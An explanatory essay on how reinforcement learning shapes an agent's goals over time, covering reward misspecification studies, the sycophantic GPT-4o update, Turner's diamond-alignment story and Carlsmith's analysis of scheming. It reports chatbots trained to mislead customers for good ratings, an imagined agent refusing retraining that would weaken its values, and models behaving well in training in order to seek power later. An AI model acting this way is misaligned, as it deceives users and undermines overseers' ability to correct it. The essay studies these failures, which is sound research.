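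Researchers have also tried to change an agent's goals by editing its network directly. A forum post from June 2025, *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, used an agent with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps in Craftax, a two-dimensional game in the style of Minecraft where many achievements have prerequisites. The experimenter first looked for internal representations of what the agent would do next, such as which item it would gather. Linear probes could predict this from the network's activity, but they did about as well using the raw observation. Pushing the network's activity along the directions the probes had found did not make the agent pursue other goals.

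Changing the weights worked better. The experimenter trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps on new rewards, such as for killing cows or making torches, and noted which weights changed most. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of these weights into the original agent made it do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy. Combining the transplants for two goals usually made the agent pursue both.

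The agent already had some experience with these goals, and the experimenter found no general slot that could hold an arbitrary goal. The post interprets the result as reinforcement strengthening reflexes that certain situations trigger, with no sign of long-range planning. This resembles a prediction in *Shard Theory*, the source of the 30-second rule, that simple agents learn every proxy that they can represent and that brings some additional reward. But the probes tested only a few candidate representations in one small agent, and the post cites other small agents with more structure, including one that plans far ahead by searching in both directions.

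For agents that learn by reflex, a new reward can apparently redirect behaviour with small changes to the network, but the reward still has to distinguish the intended outcome from the proxy.

### Ratings given before the outcome

More varied levels don't help when the reward itself favours the proxy. This can happen in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare a language model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. People often judge advice before they know how it will turn out, and *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of training on such judgements.

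The main setting was a shop where a customer asks a chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot can see, then buys one or leaves. Suppose the customer wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. If the chatbot claims that one does, it raises the customer's expectations and is rewarded with a good rating. The customer discovers the truth only after paying.

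Liang and colleagues express the difference between the two kinds of rating through the customer's state of mind z after the conversation. If s stands for the facts about the products and U for how well things turn out, then

$$\text{immediate: } \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\,U(s,z) \qquad\qquad \text{hindsight: } \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\,U(s,z)$$

Here b is the customer's beliefs about the facts, and the chatbot can change those beliefs. P comes from a separate simulation that has no access to the conversation. The chatbot can still affect the hindsight rating through what the customer buys, but making a bad television sound good does not raise that rating.

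In most of the experiments, a larger language model played the customer and simulated the consequences. A purchase that failed the customer's requirement scored −1 and no purchase scored 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO gave these averages, with ratings also on a scale from −1 to 1:

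| Feedback during training | Customer's rating | Actual benefit to customer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After consequences simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After consequences simulated by the chatbot's own base model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings were almost perfectly satisfied, but they would have been better off buying nothing. The last row suggests that the simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. Its errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so they don't reward the chatbot for misleading the customer.

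A study with 200 people found the same pattern with a different model and training method. Immediate satisfaction was nearly equal, at 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained in hindsight. After participants learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71 respectively. The regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the item, was 64 per cent with immediate feedback and 23 per cent with hindsight. Participants were following assigned requirements and had no money of their own at stake, so the results are better evidence about misleading claims than about how real shoppers behave.

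This failure depended on delay, since a customer who could see the outcome while rating would have had nothing to predict. It also depended on missing information, because a customer with access to the list of features could have given an accurate rating straight away. Waiting alone wouldn't fix the problem, because a customer who rates the television a month later without having taken it out of the box still relies on the chatbot's claim. The hindsight method doesn't require waiting, because it simulates the missing information.

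Varied episodes would not have helped either. The training data already covered ten kinds of product, with 6,561 combinations of feature descriptions for each, and the rating could reward a false claim about any of them. Changing γ or λ would change how training divides the credit for a high rating among the chatbot's words, but the rating would still be high.

How far the simulation must look ahead depends on how much later consequences matter. Liang and colleagues show that if it covers N steps, its comparison of two policies is off by at most

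$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where the r's are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step. If these are 1 and 0 and γ is 0.9, looking ahead 30 steps reduces the limit from 9 to 0.38. At γ = 0.99, the same 30 steps only reduce it from 99 to 73. The formula also takes the simulated steps to be correct, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may be insufficient for outcomes that unfold in many stages.

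### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem occurred in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

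OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Short-term feedback was therefore one of several suspected causes, and the account describes no test that isolates its effect.

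The checks before release had a similar weakness. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and the automated tests of its behaviour gave good results, but none of these tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, largely because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

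Delay seems to have played a smaller part here than in the shop. Some harm from bad advice comes long after a thumbs-up, but the sycophancy itself was visible at once. Testers sensed that something was wrong before release, and by the Sunday after release OpenAI could see that the behaviour was unacceptable. OpenAI lacked a reward or a test that counted sycophancy as a fault.

OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help when people later discover that the advice was poor, like the customers in Liang and colleagues' study, who changed their ratings because they learned a specific fact about their purchase. It might not help when people never find out, because someone whose bad plan ChatGPT praised may be just as satisfied a month later.

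### Mistaking people's means for their ends

Even accurate human judgements can produce a misspecified reward if a program misinterprets them. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant that assumes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables, when she would prefer a healthier ice cream.

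The mathematical example has three states. In the common state, the agent gets no reward, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. Success takes it to the instrumental goal, a means to the terminal goal, where it gets a reward of −1 for every step it spends there. It can stay or move on to the terminal goal, the end that people want, which gives a reward of M and returns the agent to the common state.

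Take M = 20 and ε = 1/100. A full round lasts 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible. Now suppose the reward function mistakenly gives 0.2 per step at the instrumental goal instead of −1, an error of 1.2, which is small next to the reward of 20. A full round then appears to earn 20.2, or about 0.198 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal appears to earn 0.2 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and truly earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

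Such errors arise because people choose partly by what they expect to happen next. In a common method of reward learning, people compare two short recordings of behaviour, and the program assumes that they prefer the one with more reward in it. Marklund and colleagues suppose instead that people also count the value V of the situation where each recording ends, meaning the future reward they anticipate from there. When two one-step recordings start from the same situation, the starting reward cancels, and the preference depends on

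$$V(s_1) - V(s_1')$$

while the program attributes it to a difference in reward, r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′). With enough comparisons, the learned reward r̂ therefore equals V plus a constant. For the same M and ε, leaving out the constant, this gives:

| Situation | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | −0.38 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 18.25 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.44 |

The agent can stay at the instrumental goal because it looks almost as good as the terminal one. Something similar happened in a 2018 study of Atari games that Marklund and colleagues cite. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high when the agent climbed the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung without completing the level.

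Delay contributes to this failure, because people value the ladder for what comes later. Longer recordings contain more of the real outcome, but Marklund and colleagues find that the program then learns a mixture of reward and value, and the severe failure persists. If the task ends and every recording runs to the end, people would have nothing left to anticipate, so under the same model their choices would depend on reward alone. More varied data would not fix the failure, because the proof already assumes unlimited data with comparisons that link every situation.

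Longer training episodes can make this problem worse. Suppose the mistaken reward for the instrumental goal is 1, and the agent arrives there knowing how many steps remain. With 10 steps left, its best plan under the mistaken reward is to wait for nine steps and then collect the 20, for a true return of 20 − 9 = 11. With 1,000 steps left, it waits for 999, and its true return is 20 − 999 = −979.

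Designers can reward progress without creating this trap if the agent loses the reward when it undoes the progress. ProCredit's reward for each turn, half the change in the share of checks passed, works this way when γ = 1. An agent that switches an alarm off and on again gains and loses the same amount, and waiting earns nothing. Marklund and colleagues point to a 1999 method by Ng, Harada and Russell that adds rewards for progress without changing how policies rank. They also cite work by Knox and colleagues showing that using the exact optimal advantage as the reward leaves the best policies unchanged. However, agents did poorly in tests where they maximised a learned approximation of it.

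## How a value about distant outcomes might be instilled

In the corridor, one-step learning carries value back by one place per success. Steven Byrnes, who draws on neuroscience in his work on AI safety, asks how this kind of learning could let a person plan a holiday a month ahead. If the brain corrects its predictions every 0.3 seconds, a month contains almost nine million steps, which Byrnes rounds up to ten million. At one step per success, a person would have to take about ten million holidays before the value reached the moment of planning.

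He still thinks the brain uses something close to TD learning. His answer to the puzzle is that a thought can last much longer than one time step. The thought "I'm getting lunch" stays active from when someone boards the bus to the restaurant until the first bite ten minutes later. When the food arrives, the brain can attach its prediction of food to that thought. On the next outing, the prediction rises as soon as the thought comes to mind. The prediction doesn't have to move back through the ten minutes step by step, so the brain may need only one lunch to learn it.

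Suppose the corridor's critic has only one number, w, which it predicts whenever the agent is thinking of the far end. Otherwise it predicts 0. Let γ = 1 and α = 1/2. On the first complete trip, the agent thinks of the far end throughout, so the estimate is the same at every place and the first nine TD errors are 0. The tenth is 1, which raises w to 0.5. The estimate at place 1 also rises to 0.5, because the critic uses the same number everywhere.

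| Complete trips so far | Estimate at place 1, with one number per place | Estimate at place 1, with one number for the thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 19 | 0.5 | 1.000 |

The agent now receives credit as soon as it forms the plan. If it enters the corridor with nothing in mind and then thinks of the far end, its value estimate rises from 0 to w, which produces a positive TD error. If it keeps the thought but leaves by a side door, the estimate drops back to 0 without any reward and w falls, so a thought that never leads to reward loses its value.

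Byrnes's example is a person who feels cold and goes upstairs for a sweater. For thirty seconds nothing good happens, but the brainstem provisionally accepts the learned prediction that something good is coming, which keeps the person climbing. Once the sweater is on, inborn circuits that respond to warmth override the prediction, and learning corrects any error in it.

Byrnes explains longer plans the same way. He once ate a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, and liked it more than he had expected, which attached value to the idea of eating it. When he idly thinks about the cake two years later, that idea is weakly active. It becomes more active when he considers a plan to get some, and more active still when he decides to order one. Each step feels slightly better than the last, so his thinking tends to move towards a plan. Because the value is attached to the idea, it need not shrink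 by a fixed factor for every second until the cake arrives.

How someone feels now can still affect how they evaluate a plan for later. Someone who feels sick today may find it unpleasant to order a cake for next week, even though they know they will have recovered by then. Byrnes suggests that they might order it anyway by thinking of themselves as someone with good foresight, which is a different thought and is evaluated differently.

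Interruptions pose a problem for this theory. Suppose a student thinks of taking the square root of both sides of an equation, and 0.2 seconds later an alarm reminds them of an appointment. The alarm changes the prediction, and ordinary TD learning would then discourage the square-root idea, even though the change has no bearing on whether the idea was good. Byrnes proposes that the brain, unlike ordinary TD learning, sometimes switches learning off for a moment.

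Byrnes supports his model with arguments from introspection, evolution, neuroscience and conditioning experiments, but says he has no particularly rigorous model of the planning step. The corridor calculation doesn't depend on how the brain works, but it assumes that the agent was already thinking of the far end on its first success. Under that assumption, one-step learning can assign credit over any distance. The hard part is getting the agent to have the right thought early enough, before any reward has strengthened it.

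### From juice to distant children

Shard theory proposes that reflexes could grow into values that guide plans. In Pope and Turner's example, a baby's reflexes happen to bring some juice to its mouth. The sugar is rewarding, so the baby becomes more likely to grab juice when it sees some. Later, the baby has begun to build a world model, an internal picture of its surroundings that includes things out of sight. If the juice is behind the baby and it turns round, finds the juice and drinks, the reward strengthens turning round when the world model places juice behind it. Once the baby can imagine the results of several actions in a row, the same influence can favour any plan that the world model predicts will end in juice.

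The original reward came seconds after the agent grabbed the juice, but the agent can now plan for juice that is hours away. Its goal horizon has grown, without needing any reward that arrived hours late, because its value for juice now affects its decisions when it predicts juice as well as when it sees it.

Shard theory also predicts that a value acts most strongly in situations like those in which reinforcement strengthened it. In Pope and Turner's example, the rewards of helping a child in need, such as a smile, mostly come face to face. Seeing a child in trouble therefore activates a person's concern strongly. Merely knowing that the child exists activates it less, and knowing that people are suffering somewhere activates it less still. This pattern is familiar, but it has other possible explanations. People may be surer that they can help a child in front of them, or evolution may have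 favoured concern for those nearby.

If the prediction is right, a value that formed close to reward will be weak in situations where an agent has to start planning for something remote. Some evidence comes from the maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a version whose cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent often went to the corner instead. The paper concludes that the network pursues several goals depending on context and represents them redundantly in many places.

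A forum post with the same title, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, examines the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. The further this square was from the cheese in a straight line, the less likely the agent was to go for the cheese. A simple statistical model using four features of the maze, including this distance, correctly predicted the agent's choice in 83.3 per cent of new mazes. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 69.1 per cent, so using the features removed nearly half of the errors. In a second set of 10,000 runs, however, the distance did not predict the choice in some versions of the analysis.

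This fits shard theory, because mazes with the cheese close to the deciding square look more like the training mazes. But the distance is spatial, so we can learn little from the result about delay. It is also too simple to describe the agent as having a cheese value that competes with a corner value, though this seems to fit one maze, in which the agent came within three squares of the cheese and still left for the corner. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* reports that the researchers had dismissed behaviour that didn't match these two goals as exceptions, and later decided that the agent's goals were richer.

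### Turner's diamond story

If values are strongest in situations like those in which they were reinforced, a designer could try to reinforce the same value in as many situations as possible. Turner develops this idea into a detailed story in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022). He wants an agent that comes to care about diamonds while it is still simple and keeps caring about them as it becomes far more capable. Diamonds stand in for human values because they are much easier to describe. The story counts as a success even though the AI in it kills everyone, since the only question is whether training can instil a chosen value.

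Turner's agent has a concept of a diamond before it receives any reward. It gets the concept from pretraining, in which a large network learns to predict text, images and other data. It then learns to move about by imitating people, including people who walk towards diamonds because they want them.

Reinforcement learning begins with a diamond in plain view. The agent receives a reward for approaching it and a penalty for approaching a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object that isn't a diamond. Turner expects the updates to connect "diamond nearby" to "approach", because the network already represents both and few other simple rules fit all the cases. He also offers the agent gambles, such as a choice between two diamonds for certain, which brings a negative reward, and a 50 per cent chance of five, which brings a positive one. The gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, and the rewards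 are meant to make the agent pursue more diamonds.

The tasks then become harder and more varied, from walking to a diamond to winning at simulated chess and solving mazes in the real world. Every task ends with the agent near a diamond and receiving a reward. If the agent succeeds 100 times at each of ten kinds of task, skill at mazes has contributed to 100 rewards, while a diamond has been present at all 1,000. Turner therefore expects the diamond value to grow the most overall. The same arithmetic applies to the hallway that four passages share.

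Turner thinks the agent probably realises, before its first step in each maze, that there is a diamond at the end. If this thought helps to choose the route, success strengthens the thought along the whole route, as in the earlier calculation for an intention that stays active. This is how the value comes to extend over time. Turner's setup also has no resets between tasks, so the agent keeps its memory from one task to the next.

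The resulting agent would still have inconsistent values. In Turner's example, the agent has an urge to look at diamonds when some are nearby, so it may stop to look and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 distant ones. It could have satisfied both wants at least as well by acquiring the distant diamonds first and looking at the nearby ones afterwards. Turner expects an agent that understands itself to notice such losses and change how it makes decisions to avoid them. It would also refuse further training that it expected to weaken its interest in diamonds.

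Turner says he made up many details of this scenario, and he doesn't present it as the most likely way for advanced AI to develop. His open questions include whether the diamond concept forms, whether the agent comes to value diamonds, and whether that value survives when the agent begins to reflect on itself. He would still be surprised if no version of the approach could work.

### Whether the thought of a diamond earns credit in a maze

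Leon Lang, an AI researcher, asked how the agent would stay interested in diamonds while it learned to do something as unrelated as solving mazes. He wrote the policy as a sum over shards:

$$\pi(\cdot \mid o) = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_i a_i(o)\, f_i(o)\Big)$$

Here o is what the agent observes, a_i(o) is how active shard i is, and f_i(o) lists how strongly that shard favours each action. Softmax turns the totals into probabilities. When a maze appears, training could change the diamond shard's f so that it also solves mazes. Or it could reduce the shard's activity in mazes while another shard takes over. Lang suggested that the second outcome might happen if the diamond shard had become so complicated that adding a new skill was hard. If this happened often enough, the diamond shard might lose all its influence.

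A junction with two turnings gives a rough test. Let f now be how much more a shard favours the correct turning than the wrong one. Suppose the diamond shard has f = 0.5 and a maze-solving shard has f = 2, both with an activity of 1, so the agent chooses correctly 92.4 per cent of the time. If α = 0.1 and a success receives a credit of 1, each activity rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.924) × f, which is about 0.004 for the diamond shard and 0.015 for the maze shard.

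Both shards become more active, but the maze shard gains four times as much. In this simple version, the diamond shard would become less active only if it favoured the wrong turning. It would lose all its influence only if something else were added, such as the limited capacity that Lang had in mind or parameters that the shards share. But it can still lose influence relative to the maze shard, and if f = 0 it gains nothing. In that case, the agent may correctly predict that a diamond lies ahead while its maze-solving habits determine every choice. Turner's agent learns by imitation before reinforcement begins, so it may already have such habits.

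Turner replied that the agent doesn't need to think about diamonds in every maze. He expects it to become interested in games and mazes too, and thinks an agent that cares about several things would still make diamonds. Taking up a fun new activity doesn't usually erase a person's other values. He called this a quantitative question, and nobody has measured the quantities for an agent like his.

Turner also said that the policy gradient credits the circuit that recognises diamonds and so keeps the diamond concept in the network. Lang doubted that reward is what keeps it there, since the concept is useful for prediction anyway. Both can be true, because prediction may preserve the concept without giving it the influence over actions that the story requires.

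The tasks themselves create another problem. If every task ends with a diamond and a reward, an agent that wants to finish tasks gets the same rewards as one that wants diamonds, as with the lamp and the far end of the corridor. Turner's early training uses sapphires and chairs to separate diamonds from other objects, but his later tasks don't separate diamonds from success. Langosco and colleagues found that the correct reward was not enough to make their agents generalise as intended, and suggested that more varied environments or a learner with different built-in tendencies might be necessary. Here the extra variety would have to include tasks that end with neither a diamond nor a reward, and diamonds that come without a task.

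### Wanting to be near diamonds

The agent is rewarded near diamonds, so it may come to want to be near them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a critic of shard theory, expected training to produce an assortment of desires for glittering things, stones cut in a certain style and being near diamonds, instead of a desire for diamonds to exist. Turner asked why these desires would replace a value about diamonds rather than form alongside it. He agreed that failing to form the right value was one of the main ways his story could go wrong, but thought fairly simple changes to training might solve the problem.

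In the comments on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, went further and argued that nothing in the proposed training rewards the agent for causing more diamonds to exist. It might never think of making any, or might even come to dislike distant diamonds. He suggested rewarding it for the total amount of diamond in its surroundings. Turner accepted that a designer could add diamond-making to the tasks, but he expected the wish to acquire diamonds to lead the agent to make them anyway. As an example, he said he would like to see vast solar collectors built around stars, although nobody ever rewarded him for building one.

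That analogy assumes that the agent generalises the way Turner does. Wentworth's remedy does not need that assumption, but it requires someone to measure the outcome itself, which is difficult when the diamonds are distant.

Wentworth and Turner also disagreed about mistaken rewards. Suppose an agent is rewarded for 1,000 objects, 10 of which are convincing fake diamonds. A value for things that look like diamonds fits all 1,000 rewards, while a value for real diamonds fits 990. If a value's influence grows in proportion to the number of rewards it fits, the value for lookalikes has an advantage of about 1 per cent. Wentworth expected influence to grow exponentially with the number of correct predictions. If each fake doubled the relative influence of the value for lookalikes, ten fakes would multiply it by 1,024. Turner thought a few errors would only weaken the intended value slightly.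 Wentworth later said that the exponential form was neither obvious nor essential to his argument, because there are many other ways that rewarding a stand-in can produce an agent that cares about the stand-in.

### What survives reflection

Soares also raised an objection about what happens when the agent starts to examine its own values. People care more about those in front of them than about those they only hear of. Someone who notices this inconsistency could make their values consistent by caring more about distant people or by caring less about nearby ones. The outcome depends on how they resolve the conflict, not only on how strongly they felt each value beforehand.

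Turner replied that an agent that mainly wants diamonds would reject a change it expected to reduce their number. This follows if the diamond value controls the agent's decision about the change. One commenter doubted that it would, because the agent reflects using its planning machinery, and values closely tied to planning, such as curiosity or a wish for power, could influence the result more. Another commenter proposed training the agent on reflection too, by rewarding it for concluding that it wants more diamonds. Such training might instead teach the agent only to state that conclusion.

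Soares also objected that tasks which demand real thinking would reinforce goals unrelated to diamonds, about understanding the world or using memory well. Turner accepted that his agent would acquire other values, but he and Soares had different standards for success. Soares had in mind a problem his institute had posed, building an AI that definitely optimises for diamonds. Turner only wanted an AI that makes a lot of them, and he considers a pure diamond-maximiser unnatural and the wrong goal.

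How much early training matters is uncertain too. One commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* pointed out that the post's story depends on the agent's earliest values gaining control over what it learns later. In a very large network, each update changes the parameters only slightly, so training might strengthen all useful influences at once instead of building on the first ones. The same commenter found it suspicious that the quirks of gradient descent would be exactly what alignment needs. Turner replied that this gave no reason why the plan would fail.

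### Longer episodes

A designer who doesn't want to rely on generalisation can lengthen the episode until it contains the distant outcome, so that the reward can depend on what actually happened. This requires a reliable way to recognise the outcome, little or no discounting, and a method that assigns credit to the early decisions.

The amount of training needed grows quickly as the outcome gets more distant. In Meulemans and colleagues' key-and-door task, a door ten times as far away meant about ten times as many episodes, each about ten times as long, so training took about a hundred times as many steps. For a bridge that has to stand for ten years, each real episode would take a decade, and a simulation would have to model the bridge's ageing accurately.

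There is evidence that removing the discount can improve performance on long tasks, as it did for Ma and colleagues' language-model agents. Those experiments measured how many tasks the agents completed, not what they would pursue when a stand-in for the outcome no longer matched it, so they are weak evidence about values. If the reward is flawed, extra time can also do harm. In Marklund and colleagues' example, an agent with more steps left waited longer at the wrong place.

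### Rewarding the plan

Another option is to judge a plan when the agent makes it, as in MONA, a training method that replaces reward from later consequences with an overseer's approval. Credit assignment then doesn't have to span the delay, even if the outcome is ten years away. The overseer has to predict the plan's consequences, and must be able to tell a plan that would work from one that only sounds like it would.

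Training an agent on ratings given before the outcome can fail. In Liang and colleagues' shop, a chatbot trained this way left its customers worse off. Its advice helped them on average when the consequences were simulated before rating. A judge of plans therefore seems to need information that the agent can't influence.

Even with a perfect judge, training strengthens only what the judge rewards. If an agent in the corridor is rewarded for announcing at place 1 that it will go to the far end, training strengthens the announcement, but the agent may still leave by the first side door. The designer therefore also has to reward carrying out each step. Even then, an agent that faithfully follows approved plans might care more about approval than about where the plans lead. In Byrnes's account, the judge is the agent's own critic, which is corrected by the eventual reward or disappointment, whereas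 an outside judge who never learns the outcome is not corrected in this way.

### Using concepts from pretraining

Turner's approach depends on pretraining having already linked nearby objects to distant ones of the same kind. A network that has read about diamonds in mines, museums and laboratories may represent them all in a similar way, so rewarding it for approaching a diamond in a room might also affect its plans for diamonds elsewhere. If so, training episodes can be short. But the concept has to be active and shaping the agent's choices when the reward comes, and the training cases have to rule out simpler concepts that would earn the same reward.

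The evidence for this is indirect. The 2025 work on temporal abstractions successfully reinforced lasting controllers inside a sequence model. This supports the idea that existing representations can bridge a delay, although the researchers had to build the controllers into their method. The maze agent preferred the place where cheese used to be, but it had no pretraining and so no wider concept of cheese to draw on. Its behavior is more a warning that agents can learn stand-ins for a goal than a test of Turner's proposal.

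Turner argues that researchers could study the early stages now, because the concept and the first value should form long before an agent becomes dangerous. He cites experiments in which neural networks of different designs learned examples from standard datasets in a similar order, which makes it more plausible that studying small models can reveal how larger ones start learning. The pattern did not hold for some artificial datasets in the same experiments. Turner's example suggests a test for the longer-range value. Researchers could train an agent only on diamonds within reach, then let it choose between looking at one nearby and securing a hundred that it has only read about.

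## Whether goals stay within the horizon of training

Turner wants an agent's values to reach further than the rewards that formed them. Other researchers see the same possibility as a danger. An agent trained on ten-minute tasks might develop a goal that takes years to achieve, and might then behave well in training only because that helps it later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls an AI a schemer if it does this as part of a plan to gain power for itself or other AIs. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), he asks whether training would give a model the long-range goals that scheming requires.

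### Two meanings of "episode"

A decision's training horizon is the longest delay after which its consequences can still change how strongly training reinforces it. The goal horizon is the longest delay at which an expected consequence can still change what the trained agent does, other things being equal. At place 1 of the corridor, the training horizon is ten decisions. A γ between 0 and 1 gives later consequences less weight, but never zero, so the horizon is still ten. Only γ = 0 reduces it to one decision.

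Carlsmith uses the term "incentivised episode" for the span that the training horizon measures. Within this span, training penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. He contrasts it with the "intuitive episode", a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, that designers choose because they give a reward at its end.

Training can favour computations that are useful beyond what someone would call an episode. The computations a transformer performs at one token also feed into its predictions of later tokens, so training favours computations that help with those predictions too. A language model can therefore learn to look further ahead than the next token, even if someone calls each single-token prediction an episode.

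The length of the training run limits how long after an action its consequences can still affect an update. If training lasts from 1 January to 1 July, no update can depend on anything that happens more than six months after the action that caused it. Carlsmith's extreme example is the state of distant galaxies in the year five trillion, which no training process on Earth can reward or penalise.

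Predictions complicate the definition of the incentivised episode. A supervisor might reward a plan today because it seems likely to succeed in a year. Carlsmith doesn't count that year as part of the episode, because the update depends on the supervisor's forecast and would be the same if the plan later failed. He says that a precise definition might get tricky. One reader of the forum version argued that the whole concept is confused and can at most support the view that training rarely pushes models towards longer-range goals.

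### How a goal could outlast the episode

An agent that collects gold coins in ten-minute episodes could have the goal of collecting as many as possible within the ten minutes, or as many as possible over all time. If its actions in one episode cannot affect later ones, both goals lead to the same behaviour and reward. No update depends on what happens after the ten minutes, so training does not directly push the agent towards a goal that extends beyond them.

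A long-range goal can even reduce reward. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem. It spends them writing an impassioned letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, because it calculates that this gives the best chance of an eventual solution. Training would penalise the letter, but only in episodes that give the model a chance to make such a trade. If one episode in 1,000 lets the coin collector give up one of its ten coins for a larger number later, the long-range goal reduces total reward by only 0.01 per cent. An engineer could overlook that as easily as the rare failures of the lamp-seeking agent.

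In the more common account of how schemers arise, the long-range goal forms independently of scheming, because goals may not come with time limits. "Solve this problem" is a natural goal to learn, and a model that has learned it may keep pursuing it past the five minutes allowed in training. Carlsmith adds that a model may measure time in tokens or simulated steps, and a training limit of 100 clicks doesn't correspond to any particular number of days in the real world.

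A long-range goal could also emerge later, when a model with a mix of short-term impulses reflects on what it wants. Some people have come to care about the distant future this way, though evolution never selected anyone for effects a trillion years away. Carlsmith gives this comparison little weight as a forecast, because many people never reflect on their goals like this, and many who do still choose short-term ones.

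In the less common account, training lengthens a model's goals because scheming earns more reward. Suppose a model understands that it is in training and has a short-term curiosity that sometimes lowers its reward. If a longer-term curiosity would lead it to seek high reward now so that it can satisfy that curiosity later, then updates that lengthen the goal would raise its reward. But gradient descent changes a network in tiny steps, each of which has to improve the reward, and making the curiosity last slightly longer may give the model no reason to behave differently in training. Carlsmith compares this to turning a man who wants to spend the evening with his family into someone devoted to the far future by slightly adjusting his synapses. He doesn't rule out the account, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve have been wrong before, as with the evolution of eyes.

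A designer can test for long-range goals by offering the coin collector the trade more often and penalising it when it accepts. This should work while the model doesn't understand its situation. A model that does understand might decline the trade because it wants more coins in the long run and expects training to change it if it accepts.

### Longer episodes

Training on month-long episodes would penalise a model for ignoring consequences within the month but put no direct pressure on it to care about anything later. On this argument alone, month-long episodes are no more likely than five-minute ones to produce a goal that outlasts them, but Carlsmith thinks they are somewhat more likely to. His most concrete reason is that a model trained on long episodes gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and learns to predict them better. If scheming requires many such habits as well as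 a goal, the model would have less left to acquire. He also suspects that a model that already cares about the next year will more readily come to care about the indefinite future than one that cares about the next five minutes, but he says he can't justify this.

Some outcomes, such as a company's profit over a year, are too distant for even long episodes to cover. The company could instead reward short-term behaviour that seems likely to lead to profit, hoping that the model comes to care about the profit. Carlsmith thinks this carries its own risk, because predictions are less precise than results. A supervisor may be able to tell that a strategy will probably make money over three years but not whether it will also do a lot of harm, so a model would earn the same approval with any of several long-range goals.

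### Selection outside the training loop

Setting γ to 0 seems a sure way to keep the training horizon at one step. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous action. Each reward depends on what it did last time and what it does now:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
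|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more immediately, but it lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. A learner with γ = 0 should ignore the next reward and defect, and agents trained with the plain policy gradient did so almost without exception.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, ranked by their reward on the interval's last step. Each learner still used γ = 0, but many populations now learned to cooperate, most often when they were large and the intervals were short. On the step used for ranking, a habitual cooperator receives 0 and a habitual defector receives −1/2. The selection process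 doesn't use γ. It favors learners with higher current reward, which depends partly on their earlier actions.

One of this effect's two sources is a longer span of evaluation, which is enough to produce cooperation. In one control experiment, the outer process was itself a policy gradient that maximised total reward over a set number of steps, and cooperation appeared only when that number was greater than one.

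The other source is a correlation between past and present actions, which Krueger and colleagues isolated with Q-learning. This method keeps a running estimate of each action's return and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. There was no outer process, γ was 0, and the agent chose at random a tenth of the time. In three of five runs, it still cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Carlsmith reprints another set of five runs from the same paper, in which two showed this result. While the agent is mostly cooperating, its estimate for cooperating stays near 0. If it switches to defecting, the first defection earns 1/2 but the following ones earn −1/2, so the estimate for defecting soon drops and the agent returns to cooperating.

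As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the game, so that whichever learner came next got the benefit of cooperating. Cooperation fell to nearly its original level in most settings, but still reached 20 per cent with ten learners and selection at every step. The remedy did not work in a more complex simulation, where a program recommended news articles and its recommendations changed what users liked and which users stayed. Population-based training made the program's recommendations more accurate, but also made users' interests change faster and further.

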